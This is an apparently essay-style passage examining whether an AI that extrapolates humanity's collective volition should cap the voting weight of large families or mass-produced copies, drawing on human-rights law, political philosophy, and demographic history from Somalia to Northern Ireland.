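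In *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the first treaty, explains that equal suffrage requires one elector's vote to be equal to another's. A state may set objective and reasonable conditions on voting, such as a minimum age. It may not unreasonably bar people from standing for office because of their descent.

These rules might not forbid a cap. Lawyers usually take discrimination by birth to mean penalizing people because their parents were unmarried or belonged to a low caste. But the treaty's list of forbidden grounds ends with "other status", and how many siblings someone has is as much an accident of birth as whether their parents married.

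A bigger difficulty is that CEV isn't an election. The UN Human Rights Committee reads "public affairs" as including international policy, but it also requires a secret ballot and doesn't let voters waive secrecy. An AI that worked out everyone's wishes by examining their minds could hardly comply with that. CEV also counts babies, whom no state allows to vote. The treaties are therefore more useful as evidence of what people consider fair than as a legal obstacle to a cap.

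In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argues that majority voting respects people who disagree about justice but still have to make decisions together, because it gives each person's view the greatest weight compatible with equal weight for everyone else's. A cap fails this standard, since a family's twentieth child could have more weight without having more than anyone else.

Charles Beitz is less attached to exact equality. In *Political Equality* (1989), he asks whether every citizen could reasonably accept the terms on which they take part in politics, and the interests he considers include being publicly recognized as an equal. On this view, a cap might be acceptable if nobody saw a small weight as a judgment on its holder. That seems unlikely, given how many Somalis resent the half share in the 4.5 formula.

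Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that people have a claim against inferiority, meaning a claim that no one stand above or below anyone else. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he explains that one person can be another's inferior without being under their control, if the other has more power over third parties. He thinks members of a lower caste are inferior to each member of a higher one in this way. An only child with two units wouldn't control the twentieth child, but would have twenty times as much influence over everyone else.

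One of Kolodny's examples suggests that the complaint stands even if a defender of the cap is right that both amounts are negligible in a world of 8.2 billion people. In the example, a state announces harsher punishments for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people, but the two punishments deter attackers equally well. Black people are no less safe, but they can still object that the state regards them as less important. Equal votes can likewise publicly express that people are equally important. *Inequality as a Challenge to Democracy*, a chapter by the International Panel on Social Progress, argues that democracy lets everyone see that they are being treated as equals even though they disagree.

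### The person whom others outnumber

Someone from a small community with its own language may have neighbors with much larger families. She didn't choose how large their families would be any more than the twentieth child chose her siblings. If the neighbors' descendants come to outnumber her community a hundred to one, they could shape the world around her according to wishes she doesn't share.

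Equal votes can be unfair to minorities even if nobody has extra children. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail. If people had more votes on decisions that affected them more, all three would pass, and everyone would have more control over their own life.

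In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend a similar principle, that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. A person's stakes are how much the decision affects their interests, whether or not they feel strongly about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think votes in general elections should be equal because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes can let people who are hardly affected overrule those with much to lose.

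They also prove a short theorem about such votes. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between $x$ and $y$, person $i$'s vote has the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of $f(I_i)$ across all people wins, because each vote counts for as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, measured by $f$.

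Weighting by stakes would help a small community on issues that matter more to it than to its neighbors, but it wouldn't stop a group from gaining influence by growing. Suppose ten people each have a stake of five units in keeping their language in the local school, and forty neighbors each have a stake of one unit in dropping it. The ten win by 50 to 40. But if the neighbors have fifteen more children who each also have a stake of one unit in dropping it, the ten lose by 55 to 50.

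Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle doesn't support a lineage cap either. The twentieth child has as much to lose as an only child if the AI makes a mistake, so the principle would usually give them equal weight. Their claim that parents of many children needn't have more power than parents of few is about who should represent children in politics, a task they suggest all voters could share. An AI that extrapolated each child's own volition wouldn't need anyone to represent the children.

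Applying the theorem to CEV raises a further problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain that a vote is still necessary after measuring people's stakes, because a person's stake is how much their interests depend on the choice, not which option serves them. An AI that had extrapolated everyone's volition might know both, and could add up interests without a vote. Dr. Evil could then still gain influence by creating a trillion beings with interests of their own.

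### Comparing the two complaints

Other people's decisions to have children affect both of these people, and neither could have prevented those decisions. Protections for individuals would also help both. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that human rights let people decide matters in which only they have a stake, such as what they think. If the AI had to respect such rights, the neighbors' descendants couldn't make the woman give up her beliefs, and the only child couldn't join in imposing beliefs on the twentieth.

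But the losses are spread very differently. Suppose a couple has twenty children instead of two in a world of 8.2 billion people. Under headcount weighting, the eighteen extra children reduce every other person's share of the total by about 0.0000002% of what it was. Under the descent split, each of the twenty siblings has 90% less weight than if there were only two. About eighteen people's worth of influence is lost in both cases, but a cap takes it from the twenty siblings instead of from billions of people.

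How much this matters depends on whether one adds up small losses. T. M. Scanlon and many philosophers influenced by him compare individuals' complaints one at a time, so for them the twentieth child has a far stronger complaint than anyone outside her family. A utilitarian would add up the outsiders' losses and might find that the total equals hers.

The complaints also differ in whom people compare themselves with. Under headcount weighting, the outnumbered woman has as much weight as anyone alive, while under the cap, the twentieth child has less than most people. The woman's community has lost influence, but Kolodny holds that if a social arrangement is objectionable, some individual must have an objection on their own behalf. She can still object to how her neighbors' descendants treat her, but it is harder for her to object to their number, since each has the same say as she does.

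For ordinary families, then, the child has the stronger complaint. Dr. Evil's archive is different, because his copies reduce every other person's influence by 99.3%. But the size of the individual losses alone still doesn't justify capping the copies. Each capped copy would keep only a trillionth of a unit, so it would lose slightly more than anyone else would lose without a cap.

A better reason to cap copies of a person is that they agree because that person arranged it. If they share the original's single unit of weight, their common view has exactly as much influence as it had before the copying began. A twentieth child can't rely on her siblings to represent her view, because they may disagree with her. Parents also shape their children's opinions, so the difference is one of degree, but it is very large.

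### Whether the exception for illegal copies reaches children

Under Bostrom and Shulman's principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two beings that work alike and have identical experiences have equal moral status, whatever their origins. A companion principle applies the same rule to beings that differ only in what they are made of, such as a person and a perfect emulation of that person's brain. The main purpose of both is to keep digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

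However, Bostrom and Shulman don't think equal status always requires equal treatment. A parent may put their own child first, for example, and a promise to someone can be a reason to treat them differently from others. The exception for illegally mass-replicated copies comes under "overriding practical reasons". Limiting the copies' political power would reduce the incentive to make them and the harm if someone made them anyway.

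Children of a large family don't fit the exception. Their parents broke no law, even twenty children are far from mass production, and a child isn't a replica of anyone. The practical reasons are also weak in their case, because very few parents have children to gain influence and one family's effect on the total is negligible. The exception applies better to the sponsor who commissions a thousand children, but even he would gain far less than one part in a million of the world's weight.

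A government could try to stretch the exception by making large families illegal. China's one-child policy shows how such a law can harm children. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born in breach of the policy. Unregistered children had difficulty going to school or getting medical care. In January 2016, the government ordered officials to register everyone. It seems wrong to let a child's claims depend on whether her parents had permission to have her, so illegality alone can't justify the exception. The scale of the copying and the similarity of the copies must also support it.

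Shulman and Bostrom would test special rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans in a similar situation. In their hypothetical case of babies made from garden debris, they suggest limiting the number of babies but never suggest giving each one a fraction of a vote. They suggest that only exact duplicates share a vote. Their test therefore supports Dearnaley's rule for copies, but gives little support for extending it to children.

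They also warn anyone who wants to keep a special privilege for humans to first consider similar positions that people once used to justify oppression. They ask whether such a privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The same question applies to a rule that gives families with few children more weight per person.

### Who would lose the most

A cap would affect populations very differently, even though it applies the same rule to every family. According to UN estimates for 2024, women in Somalia, Chad, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have about six children on average. In South Korea, the figure was 0.75. If every couple had its country's average number of children, the descent split would give each child in the four African countries a third of a unit after the parents died, and each South Korean child 2.67 units. That eight-to-one ratio would grow to 64 to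 one in the next generation.

The long-run effect on whole regions would be smaller but still large. About 15% of the world's people live in sub-Saharan Africa, and UN projections imply that about a third will by 2100. If the region's share of the weight stayed at 15%, each person there in 2100 would count a little over a third as much as a person elsewhere. The gap between Kerala and Rajasthan is much smaller.

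The argument that parents should bear the consequences of their choices is also weakest in poor countries. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organization, estimated that 218 million women in low- and middle-income countries wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2019 but weren't using modern contraception. Parents may also have more children because they expect some to die, or because they will depend on their children in old age.

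Weighting by stakes could give a poor person more weight on a decision that affected their income, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function $f$ can, as they note, give any finite degree of priority to the worst-off. A lineage cap would often give the same person less weight on every decision.

A cap would also affect religious groups unequally. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have about 6.5 children on average, and secular Jewish women have about two. After one generation, an ultra-Orthodox child would have about 0.31 units and a secular child about one. The rule wouldn't mention religion or race, but that isn't always a defense. In *Althammer v. Austria* (2003), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects if it disproportionately harms a protected group without objective and reasonable grounds. Stopping Dr. Evil would probably be a reasonable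 ground for a cap on copies, but it would be much harder to show that stopping him required a cap on the ultra-Orthodox.

Governments and writers have also long treated a rival group's births as a threat. In the early 1900s, US President Theodore Roosevelt warned of "race suicide" because Americans of older Protestant stock were having fewer children than immigrants. In 1924, Congress limited immigration from each country to 2% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1890. Legislators chose the 1890 census because most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived later. Anyone who chose a base date for a lineage cap could favor some groups in the same way.

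In India, U. N. Mukherji published a pamphlet in 1909 that called Hindus a dying race and compared them with the country's growing Muslim population. A century later, Hindus were still about 80% of Indians. Muslims have more children than Hindus, but the difference has shrunk. In national surveys, Muslims had 4.4 children per woman and Hindus had 3.3 in 1992–93, compared with 2.4 and 1.9 in 2019–21.

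Northern Ireland lends more support to such fears, because the predicted change took place there. Catholics were about a third of the population in the 1920s, and in the 2021 census people brought up as Catholics outnumbered those brought up as Protestants. A cap set in the 1920s would have kept Catholics at roughly a third of the weight and protected a Protestant majority that was already discriminating against them. In May 1969 Terence O'Neill, who had just resigned as prime minister of Northern Ireland, said that Catholics with good jobs and houses would live like Protestants and refuse to have eighteen children. He was arguing for reform, but his remark shows how easily concern about a group's numbers turns into contempt for its members.

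This doesn't prove that everyone who supports a cap is hostile to large families. A cap might calm people's fears about a rival group's births, because those births would no longer threaten anyone's influence. But it would do so by giving the fearful group what it wanted and reducing the influence of children who had done nothing to cause those fears.

### Reducing the wrong

Designers could guarantee everyone a minimum weight, for example by giving each living person half a unit plus half their weight under the descent split. After the parents die in the ten-family example, each of the twenty siblings would have 0.55 units and each child in the smaller families would have one. The large family would have 37.9% of the total weight, compared with 10% under the descent split and 52.6% by headcount.

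However, a guaranteed minimum rules out a true cap. If each person has at least $m$ units, a lineage of $n$ people has at least $mn$, which grows without limit as $n$ does. With a minimum of half a unit, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would have at least 500 billion units and still outweigh everyone else. To hold them below 1% of the total, the minimum would have to be less than about a 14,000th of a unit, which would be almost worthless to the twentieth child. The minimum is therefore useful only if all the copies share a single minimum. Designers who accept that could give every person born a full unit and cap only copies, as Dearnaley proposes. This would work unless someone found a way to produce children nearly as fast as copies.

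Another possibility is to cap a lineage only if someone proves that its founder created people to gain influence. This would spare nearly all ordinary families, but investigators would make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 large families are trying to gain influence, and investigators judge each family correctly 99% of the time. They would identify 99 of the 100 but also accuse 999 innocent families, so about 91% of the accused would be innocent. Investigators might also be more likely to suspect groups they dislike. An AI that understood people's motives could be more accurate, but many motives are mixed. Parents may want nine children both because they love children and because they hope to spread their faith.

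Even a correct verdict would apply to the founder and not the children. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on reproduction by very capable AIs to campaign finance laws, which may restrict how billionaires use their freedom of speech. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts reasonable limits on campaign spending if one side's money would otherwise distort the result. Such laws restrict the spender but not the votes of the people he persuades. A similar rule for the sponsor with a thousand children would take away his own unit and let each child keep a full one. His side would still gain 999 units if all the children agreed with him, but that is only about 0.00001% of the total. The rule would fail against a trillion copies because their maker would gladly give up one unit to create them.

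The designers could also cap influence but require the AI to care equally about everyone's welfare. This would keep the twentieth child from depending on other people's goodwill for food, safety or medical care. But it would build into the AI a moral judgment that Yudkowsky wanted to leave to people's extrapolated volitions, and the designers would have to define welfare carefully. If a person's welfare meant getting whatever they wanted, each Dr. Evil who wanted to rule the world would have a claim to rule it, and the copies would regain through their welfare all the influence the cap took away.

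The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished between personal preferences, about a person's own life, and external preferences, about what other people have or do. The AI could count everyone's personal preferences equally and apply the cap only to external ones. Each of Dr. Evil's copies would then have a claim to a decent life but almost no say in other people's lives.

A trillion decent lives could still use up most of the world's resources. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise might be possible if digital minds make the economy vastly larger. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that benefit far more from the same amount, and giving humans 0.01% and the digital minds the rest. They argue that the last option could be over 90% as good for humans as having everything, and almost as good for the digital minds as having everything. A guaranteed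 portion like this could protect people who are outnumbered without reducing any child's weight.

If the designers capped influence anyway, the twentieth child would have as much control over her own life as anyone else. Her complaint would cover only decisions about the world she shares with others, where an only child would still have twenty times her weight.
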